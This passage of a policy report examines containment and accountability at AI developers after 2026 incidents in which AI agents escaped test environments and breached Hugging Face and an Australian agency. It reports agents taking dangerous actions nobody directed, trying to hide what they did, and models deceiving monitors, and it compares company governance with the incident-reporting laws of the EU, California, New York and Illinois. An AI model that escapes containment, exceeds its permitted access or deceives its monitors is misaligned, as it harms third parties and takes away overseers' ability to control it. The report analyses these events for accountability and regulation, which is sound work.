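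The hearing had the first parts of accountability in Bovens's sense, because an executive had to explain the company's conduct and elected politicians questioned him and passed judgement. They also got him to make a useful admission about the breach going undiscovered, which OpenAI had little reason to volunteer. The consequences were less certain. The government set up a task force and began to consider whether the breach had broken Australian law. It was also considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome, and planned dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027.

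A separate Australian Senate inquiry is examining AI and data centres. Its chair, the Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young, wrote to Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking them to appear, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. She said Altman had serious questions to answer about the breaches.

### Investigations in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). Infobae reports that the inquiry also covers METR, which had helped examine the incidents. On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents,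 safeguards and marketing. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

Anthropic applied to list its shares the same day and warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. As of 4 November, the FTC had announced no formal action against either company and no date for the testimony. In September, US Senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation into the Hugging Face breach.

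FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson does not accept that the agents went rogue. He said in September that reviews of the logs showed the systems following instructions, whereas OpenAI describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". The two descriptions are partly compatible, since an agent can pursue an assigned goal by means that nobody chose. The distinction makes little difference to the victim, because OpenAI built the agents and ran the test either way.

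Ferguson also co-chairs a federal task force that has ordered all AI companies to report security incidents immediately. That order addresses the delay in the Australian case more directly than any fine would, though a company can't report a breach it hasn't found.

State officials acted sooner. In August, a coalition of attorneys general demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show the tests were safe, and that it protect employees who reported harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month. OpenAI paused some of its work, but it set the terms of the pause itself.

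### California's lawsuit

California went furthest and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community at large. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, a little public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected, and complained that the state had singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. Disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google give that complaint some support, but it does not address the allegation about the subpoenas.

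One of California's allegations bears directly on OpenAI's newer safeguards. The state says that on 20 September OpenAI detected an agent's escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If so, OpenAI took much longer to stop the run than its 30-minute rule allows.

California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than OpenAI says it spends in a day on reviewing its records. The total could be far larger if a court counted violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements or of people misled. But the more serious threat is that the state also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any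 profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

California also wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost. In their own disclosures, the companies promised much less. Anthropic offered its victims help with repairs. OpenAI (2026) offered Hugging Face a joint investigation and access to its models for defensive work, but did not mention payment.

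## Who inside the company decides, and who can overrule them?

On-call staff make many containment decisions, such as the one at OpenAI in June to let an evaluation continue after an alarm. Companies have written much more about the slower decision of whether to release a model that may have crossed a capability threshold.

### OpenAI's committees

At OpenAI, the staff who test a model report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's safety leaders. The group judges whether the model has reached the High or Critical level and whether its safeguards are adequate. Under the framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025, the group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk, so he can release a model against the group's advice. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urged OpenAI to remove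 that power.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can overrule the chief executive. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could order safety measures, up to halting a release. The Foundation also appoints the company's directors and can replace them.

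This is probably the strongest formal veto at any of the five American developers, but it is less clear how independent its holders are. When the new structure took effect, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, was an exception. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had also advised the US government's AI testing centre. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, according to *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026).

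Christiano is an unlikely choice if OpenAI wanted a compliant overseer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also wrote that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can apply that test to the committee only if it publishes what it asked for and what management did in response.

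### Anthropic's officer and its Trust

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in 2025, let the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of implementing the policy, make the final decision on whether a release could go ahead. They received the test results and a report on the safeguards, and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before proceeding. Few developers describe a comparable post. The first two Responsible Scaling Officers were co-founders, so they had the standing to object to a release but also a large personal stake in the company's success.

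The Trust has five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Its main power is to elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, says the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan. The board could dismiss the chief executive over a release, but that is a drastic response to a disagreement about one model, and it may be too slow if staff are already using the model.

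Since February 2026 the Trust has had a more direct say in one situation. Anthropic now publishes risk reports that assess both a model's overall danger and its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what other companies' models already create. If a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, the board and the Trust must both approve it, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This check is sensible because a company under commercial pressure will easily persuade itself that its rivals have already done the damage. In April Anthropic also authorised the Trust to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers, and it required regular briefings.

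The Trust's usefulness still depends on what the trustees know about AI and how willing they are to use these powers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi writes that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. A trustee who is good at choosing directors may not be able to tell whether a test brought out a model's full ability.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has named several committees but has not made clear which can stop a release. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, when a model reaches a warning threshold, the response goes to bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, or a compliance council at Google. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute still could not tell which of them, if any, could halt a deployment independently of executives. It recommended that the company appoint an executive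 risk officer and commission independent audits.

Meta's first framework, also from February 2025, left the judgement to "senior-level decision-makers". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, holds about 60 per cent of the shareholder votes, according to the investor site Webull. At the next board election, he could therefore vote out directors who had blocked a release he wanted.

The institute found no procedure at xAI that connects a breached threshold to a decision about release. The company might find that a model had failed a test and have no rule about what to do next. xAI is now part of SpaceX, where Elon Musk has significant voting power through a special class of shares.

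The table gives the position at the start of December 2026, as far as the companies have made it public.

| Company | Person or body | Power over a release | Who appoints them | Who can remove or overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Recommends only | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI's leadership |
| OpenAI | Chief executive | Decides | Company board | Company board; Safety and Security Committee on safety |
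| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Can order a halt | Foundation board | Foundation board |
| Anthropic | Chief executive, with the Responsible Scaling Officer under the 2025 policy | Decides | Board, for the chief executive | Board, for the chief executive |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Must approve if the decision rests partly on marginal risk; elects four of seven directors | Existing trustees | Founders and employees, acting together |
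| Google DeepMind | Safety councils | Review; no independent veto disclosed | Not clearly stated | Not clearly stated |
| Meta | Senior executives | Decide | Chief executive and board | Zuckerberg, through his votes |
| xAI | Management | No procedure linked to thresholds | Musk and the SpaceX board | Musk, through his votes |

### How the written rules compare

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, shows how unusual even these arrangements are. Researchers at SaferAI, a French organisation, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent.

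Governance had the widest gap between the median company and best practice. The median score was 20 per cent, while a company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored 75. SaferAI suggests that this may be because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. If so, companies could fix much of the problem without waiting for new science. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75 per cent. Many frameworks did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto, and phrases such as "may consider" left companies free to decide whether to pause.

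The researchers graded documents, so a company with good habits but a poorly written framework would have scored badly. They recorded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the scoring required judgement. They also held a young industry to the standards of industries with decades of practice. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they graded, so its score is out of date.

### How the promise to pause changed

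All of these people apply rules that their own companies can rewrite. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, changes needed the board's approval after consultation with the Trust, but the Trust could not veto them.

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to hold back a model if it could not meet its own safety standards, though the policy allowed it to lower the requirements if a competitor had passed the same threshold without equivalent protections. Version 3.0 of the policy weakened that promise much further. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

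The new version took effect on 24 February, the day Anthropic's staff received an early version of Mythos Preview. The public did not yet know that the model existed, so nobody outside the company could have asked at the time whether it had prompted the rule change. The shared date does not prove that it did.

Anthropic said the revision would keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Its main argument against pausing alone was that the least careful developers would then set the pace, and a developer that paused could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Some protections may also be impossible for any company to achieve alone. RAND expected this to be true of security against the most determined states.

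Anthropic offered more disclosure in place of the old promise. GovAI points out that the company can use its risk reports to say it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called such changes a "moving goalpost", and the institute asked Anthropic to reverse this one. In The Indian Express, the researchers Sharma and Monalisa describe critics' worry that each company can consider itself responsible while the race as a whole remains irresponsible. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects to Anthropic's claim that staying at the frontier lets it set an example. He thinks competing for the lead also makes others race, and that Anthropic's example is not good enough to justify that.

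Anthropic is right that stopping alone would not stop anyone else, but its promise is much weaker now that it depends on Anthropic having a significant lead. When the race is close, a company is least likely to have such a lead and most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it is ahead. Under the old promise, an outsider could compare the company's conduct with its own safety standards without first deciding who was winning.

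Other companies made similar changes. In July 2026 the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached their own red lines. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for instance, allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. SaferAI had warned about rules of this kind. If every company measures its own risk against its competitors', standards can fall across the industry even if no company seems to have lowered its own by much.

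For the July index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Five companies answered the institute's survey, but xAI did not, so the reviewers graded it using only public information.

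Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The French developer Mistral, which came last, complained that the method penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own controls. The reviewers also decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The letter grades are best read as informed opinions. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of a policy.

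Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is a public archive of safety goals that the company has completed or significantly modified. The archive makes it harder to drop a goal quietly, but readers still learn of a change only after the company has made it. Anthropic also plans to publish a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

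### What the stock-market listing added

Competition is the pressure developers mention most often, but those that sell shares to the public must also satisfy investors. Anthropic published its listing document on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large for Anthropic to insure against.

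Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies new listings, told CBS News that companies commonly publish long lists of risks. These warnings help protect a company from investors who later claim it misled them, so a warning is not necessarily a prediction. But *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) quotes one from Anthropic that is harder to dismiss as boilerplate, which says the company "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Unlike an earthquake or a recession, releasing such a model would be the company's own decision.

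Anthropic's spending commitments make delay expensive. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with almost $70 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That would absorb a full year of revenue at its third-quarter rate, about $68 billion. Some of the cloud contracts require payment "regardless of actual usage", so Anthropic would still owe those payments if it paused its models. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and could easily survive a delay of weeks, but a year without a new product would be much harder.

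The founders have protected themselves from shareholders who might object to a delay. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Amodei owned only about 2 per cent of the company before the listing. But he and his six co-founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. Public shareholders cannot outvote that share, nor can they outvote the Trust on its four directors. This arrangement would be valuable if investors wanted a reckless release and the founders did not, but it is equally effective against investors who want more caution than the founders do.

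The Trust also has less protection than its board seats suggest. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. Under the new structure, according to thezvi, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. If, for 90 days in a row, fewer than three founders remain in the group that holds their special vote, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share that carries the vote disappears. By then most of the founders would have left, and the Trust would have far more influence.

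Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public mission alongside shareholders' returns. This gives them legal protection if they delay a profitable model. However, under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so a hospital attacked by a model could not sue to enforce it.

By the end of November, investor pressure had not stopped Anthropic from acting cautiously. Within two weeks of the listing, it paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks. It also introduced a 14-day wait before staff may use a newly trained model to research its successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the delays costly and said that no particular safety risk had caused them. As with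 Mythos Preview, Anthropic did more than its own policy required.

One critic told Fortune that if OpenAI goes public and investors dislike its structure, the company might ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement. That agreement includes the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release.

### What staff can do

Employees often know about a problem before any director does. Anthropic's 2025 policy let them report possible violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about the officer could go to the board. Such a channel works only if people trust it. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but that the company undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company and by suppressing dissent in other ways. California law now protects some employees who report catastrophic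 risks, though the prospect of a lawsuit afterwards does little to reassure someone deciding whether to speak.

Employees who give up on internal channels can resign. Jacob Coxon did so on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He said that neither company was acting responsibly and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Some researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of his criticism, which makes it harder to dismiss as one employee's disappointment. The resignation attracted attention, as Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) noted, but it also ended his access to the company's models and meetings.

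He also gave up money by leaving before his shares vested, NDTV reported. Kornbluh writes that hundreds of Anthropic employees are now worth more than $100 million each because of the listing. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell, although non-founder employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day. During that wait, an engineer who argues for delaying a model may be putting her own savings at risk. Afterwards, the same wealth could make her freer to object, because she would no longer need the job.

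Anthropic gives its employees votes on a narrow set of issues through another class of shares. According to thezvi, these votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. That is better than giving the most influence to employees who plan to keep the most for themselves, but the value of the pledged shares also rises with the share price.

Staff can provide an internal check, but at OpenAI they helped defeat one. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board had not cited a dispute about any particular model, and it had explained its decision badly. It had the formal power to remove the chief executive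 but could not make the decision last, and directors who consider blocking an important release today will remember that.

### The people outside

Internal governance has advantages over any outside regulator. Insiders can read the logs, question the people who ran the tests and stop a model within minutes. A second person who must sign off may catch a mistake before release, and a committee that asks for another week of testing may get it. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and OpenAI withdrew its long-horizon model through internal decisions, before any law required them to.

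In Bovens's terms, a chief executive who must explain a release to a board that can dismiss him is accountable to that board. Hugging Face and Services Australia had no part in that relationship. They could not ask why OpenAI had run its agents with so little monitoring, and they had no vote on the people who allowed it. Sharma and Monalisa contrast this with government, where citizens can vote leaders out and challenge laws.

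The companies' best argument is that a body such as the Trust represents the public because its members have nothing to gain financially. That removes one conflict of interest, and it may produce better decisions than a public vote would. But trustees choose their own successors, and the public can neither question nor replace them. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that much depends on whether a model's developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Good internal governance can make a company more willing to hold a model back, but a requirement that the company cannot rewrite has to come from outside the company.

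## What do laws require, and where do they stop?

Most of the laws that now cover containment require a developer to publish and follow safety rules, but let the developer decide what those rules say. By December 2026, two of these laws were in force, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act and the first parts of Illinois's SB 315 were due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Of the four, only the European law lets a regulator have a frontier model withdrawn on safety grounds, and it is unclear how far that law applies to a model the developer never releases.

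### Who must do what

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models and their hardware secure. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice with detailed measures for meeting these duties. Meta refused to sign it, so the company has to show in some other way that it complies.

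California's computing threshold is ten times higher. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including the security of weights, internal use and the response to critical incidents. When they release a model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their risk assessments. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Smaller frontier developers publish a shorter transparency report, but they must report critical incidents too.

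California's emphasis on disclosure followed the defeat of an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have created a regulatory framework to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then convened a working group to advise on a new approach (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The resulting law makes companies publish some disclosures that, under the European Union's AI Act, they must send only to regulators, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out.

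The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* amended the state's own law, copying most of SB 53's wording. But New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. New York also requires large developers to register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and that office can write further rules.

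Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether they have complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
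|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who is covered | Providers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones | As in California | As in California |
| What they publish | Less than in the US; the main documents go to the regulator | Framework; transparency report at release | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |
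| What they file | Framework, model reports, serious incidents | Summaries on internal use; critical incidents | The same, plus registration every two years | The same, plus registration every year |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | General EU whistleblower law | Protection for staff who handle critical risks | No provision in the Act | Protection for staff who handle critical risks |
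| Who enforces | European Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office for registration | Attorney general; the emergency agency for registration |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

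The penalties differ far more than the duties. A fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue would be roughly $2 billion for Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year. A $1 million fine would equal less than eight minutes of that revenue, and no frontier developer would delay a model to avoid it. But a state could allege several violations at once, and a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules might do it more harm than the fine.

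Whistleblower protection in California covers only staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical incidents, as Kwon and Casper note, and Illinois uses nearly the same definition. A safety tester clearly qualifies, but an engineer who builds models, as Jacob Coxon did before he resigned from Anthropic, might not. Large developers in both states must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In Illinois, the company must also share these reports with its directors every quarter, except that a director accused in a report does not receive it.

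Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern AI auditors and certifiers. In its original 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have had some protection in court. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Neither version required frontier developers to hire an auditor, so they would have complemented a law like Illinois's without replacing it.

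### Publishing a rule, following it, and meeting a standard

A law can make a company disclose its safety policy, follow that policy, or meet a standard it did not write. The three American laws require the first two. In each state, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework.

The duty to comply improves on the Seoul commitments because the state can now sue a company that breaks its own framework, whereas before the company mainly risked embarrassment. A company also can't mislead the public about its compliance, although a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith isn't a violation.

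But each company decides how demanding its framework is. A developer could comply with this part of the law by adopting xAI's lenient limit on dishonest answers and meeting it. None of the three states requires the kind of containment plan Guidelight looked for. The framework must describe how the company responds to critical incidents, but a few general paragraphs might be enough.

The company can also change the framework, but if the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public may therefore learn of a weaker rule up to a month after it takes effect. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. The law required Anthropic to explain the change but gave nobody the power to reject the explanation.

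The Illinois audit mostly checks whether a developer kept the commitments it chose to make in its framework, so the developer can still write a weak framework but will find it harder to ignore. The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. The audit report states whether the developer has substantially complied. Cooley (2026) rightly treats this independent verification as a significant new requirement. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and it may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details before sending the report to the state.

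The EU comes closest to a standard set by law, because providers must reduce systemic risks and maintain adequate security whatever their own policies promise. Kwon and Casper point out that the Code still lets signatories define their own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable. But the Commission can disagree and demand further safeguards, or require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the market. It can fine a provider that refuses.

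No state agency has a comparable power under the American laws. In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current registration. Unlike a licence, the registration involves no review of the model's safety and covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The US government suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, but it used export controls, which Congress had not designed for this purpose.

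### When does an escape become a reportable incident?

Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the July attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, Mission Local reported, though many people would expect an AI incident law to cover such an event. The escapes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

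The explanation lies in the definition of a "critical safety incident", which is nearly identical in all three states. It covers four situations:

- Someone gains access to the weights, changes them or takes them, and the result is death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
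- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such deception do not count.

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and seems to have caused limited damage, so only the last situation could plausibly apply. It might apply because the agents tried to hide what they did, according to Sam Manning, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. But the state would also have to conclude that the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the breach would have triggered mandatory disclosure in any of the three states, even if all their laws had been in force.

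The first item in the definition is stranger, because it would not cover a foreign intelligence agency copying a frontier model's complete weights unless somebody was hurt. Yet theft is one of the main dangers that containment is meant to prevent. The European Code treats the loss of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach in itself, with an initial report due within five days.

New York's and Illinois's shorter deadlines therefore matter less than they seem to, because they don't apply to events that fall outside the definition of an incident. For events that do meet it, a limit of 72 hours is much better than 15 days, and in both states the 72 hours start once the company has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. That would make it harder to wait until an investigation is complete, as OpenAI did with the Australian Medicare breach.

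Reporting also doesn't help the victim directly, since none of the three laws requires the developer to tell the organisation whose system its model entered. Other laws, such as those on breaches of personal data, may require this in some cases. Victims can report an incident to California through an online portal for companies and the public, run by the state's emergency services office, Cal OES. The office must review reports from developers but doesn't have to review those from the public. A victim can use the portal only if it suspects that a frontier model was involved, and several of the year's victims did not suspect this.

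Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53, a month after learning what its models had done in the attack. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had once fought the law. The reversal may be sincere, and it may also have helped a company under investigation look cooperative, but OpenAI's motives don't affect whether the law's threshold is too high.

### Three gaps on internal use

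In January 2026, Kwon and Casper examined how the EU, California and New York regulate models that a company uses only internally. They found that the rules are unclear in scope, rely on fixed assessments of systems that keep changing, and leave regulators without the information they need. Some details have changed since then.

The state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer does not have to issue a transparency report for a model that only its staff use, or for one that it shares with an outside company mainly for testing. Large developers must review their safeguards before they use a model "extensively internally", but no state defines "extensively". That requirement probably covers Anthropic's Model 2, which staff used heavily in August. It is less clear whether it would cover a stronger model that 30 researchers used for a month.

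European law is better but untested. The AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and Kwon and Casper argue that a general-purpose model comes within the Act once the company builds it into such a system. The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, but they think this exemption should not extend to commercial AI development. However, their reading concerns internal use within the EU, and the five leading developers are American. A model that runs only on American computers for American staff might not be covered.

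Later changes only partly address the lack of a definition for "extensively". From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this requirement doesn't cover "extensively". New York's new office could use its rule-making power to define the term, while Illinois copied the phrase without explaining it.

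The laws leave a gap when systems change, because a company can alter an internal model daily, and changes it considers too small to report may add up to quite different abilities. The American laws require quarterly summaries, but each developer decides which changes are substantial enough to require anything sooner. The European Code is more responsive. It requires a provider to reassess a model when the model gains new tools or much more computing power, for example, but the provider still judges whether a change undermines its earlier safety case.

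Illinois's annual audit is less frequent than a quarterly summary and won't show what a model could do at each point in the year. It could still help, because an auditor can check afterwards whether the company applied its own criteria consistently. If a developer had labelled 40 successive changes "minor", a competent auditor should ask about their combined effect.

Lack of information is the most serious of the three gaps, because it prevents regulators from noticing the other two. Regulators can demand documents only if they know what to ask for, and they may not know that an internal model exists. New York's register identifies the companies but not their internal models. The quarterly reports are summaries that omit the test data officials would need to check them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies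 submit trial plans before testing a drug on people.

Their analysis of New York remains largely accurate because it already covered the registration rule and 72-hour deadline that the governor signed into law in March 2026. Their finding that no state provides independent verification will no longer hold for Illinois once audits begin there in 2028. Illinois also protects whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to tell a regulator that a hidden model exists. The problem has attracted attention beyond AI specialists. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), published by the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that safeguards must also address risky uses "behind closed doors".

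### Six months inside the company

To see how these rules would work together, suppose that a large American developer finishes a model in January 2028, when all the provisions will be in force, and lets only its own staff use it. In March, the company retrains the model and gives it internet access. In July, the model enters the network of a firm that supplies hospitals and copies some files. Nobody is hurt, and the damage costs $2 million. The developer discovers the intrusion in August.

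| Step | EU, if the Act covers the model | California | New York and Illinois | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January: staff begin using the model | Assess and reduce risks; no detailed model report before release | Follow the framework, including any review of extensive internal use | The same; the company is already on a register | The general framework, but not that the model exists |
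| March: retraining and internet access | Reassess if the company judges the change material | Whatever the framework requires | The same | Nothing |
| Every three months | No equivalent quarterly filing | Send a confidential summary of any internal-use risk assessment | The same | Nothing |
| August: the company discovers the intrusion | Report within five days if it is a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably no report; 15 days if it qualifies | Probably no report; 72 hours if it qualifies | Nothing |
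| The following year | Answer any request for documents | Anonymous statistics, if the incident qualified | The same; in Illinois an auditor also reviews compliance | In Illinois, perhaps a redacted finding that the company broke its framework |

The company could comply with every American rule in the table without telling the supplier that anything had happened. The public would not know that the model existed, that it had gained internet access in March, or that it had left the company's control. If the company released the model in September, it would have to summarise its risk assessments, but no provision specifically requires it to mention the intrusion.

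Small changes to the facts would have changed the outcome. If the intrusion had disabled equipment and injured one patient, the developer would have had to report a loss of control to all three states. If the model had deceived its monitors to get out, the developer would have had to make the first judgement on whether the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, and it would have been the only party with the logs.

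The Illinois auditor has the best chance of discovering the problem. The auditor should find out if the company skipped a review that the framework required before the model received internet access. But if the framework didn't cover internet access, the auditor might have no deviation to report. If the same events had taken place in 2026, only the rules in the European and Californian columns would have applied.

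### The case for disclosure, and the reply

Legislators had sensible reasons to require disclosure rather than set detailed technical standards. Frontier AI changes quickly, and experts still disagree about which protections work. Legislators writing containment standards in early 2025 might have focused on what customers could do with a model and overlooked badly isolated test environments, which caused much of the trouble in 2026. Correcting the statute might then have taken years, whereas a company can revise its own framework in weeks.

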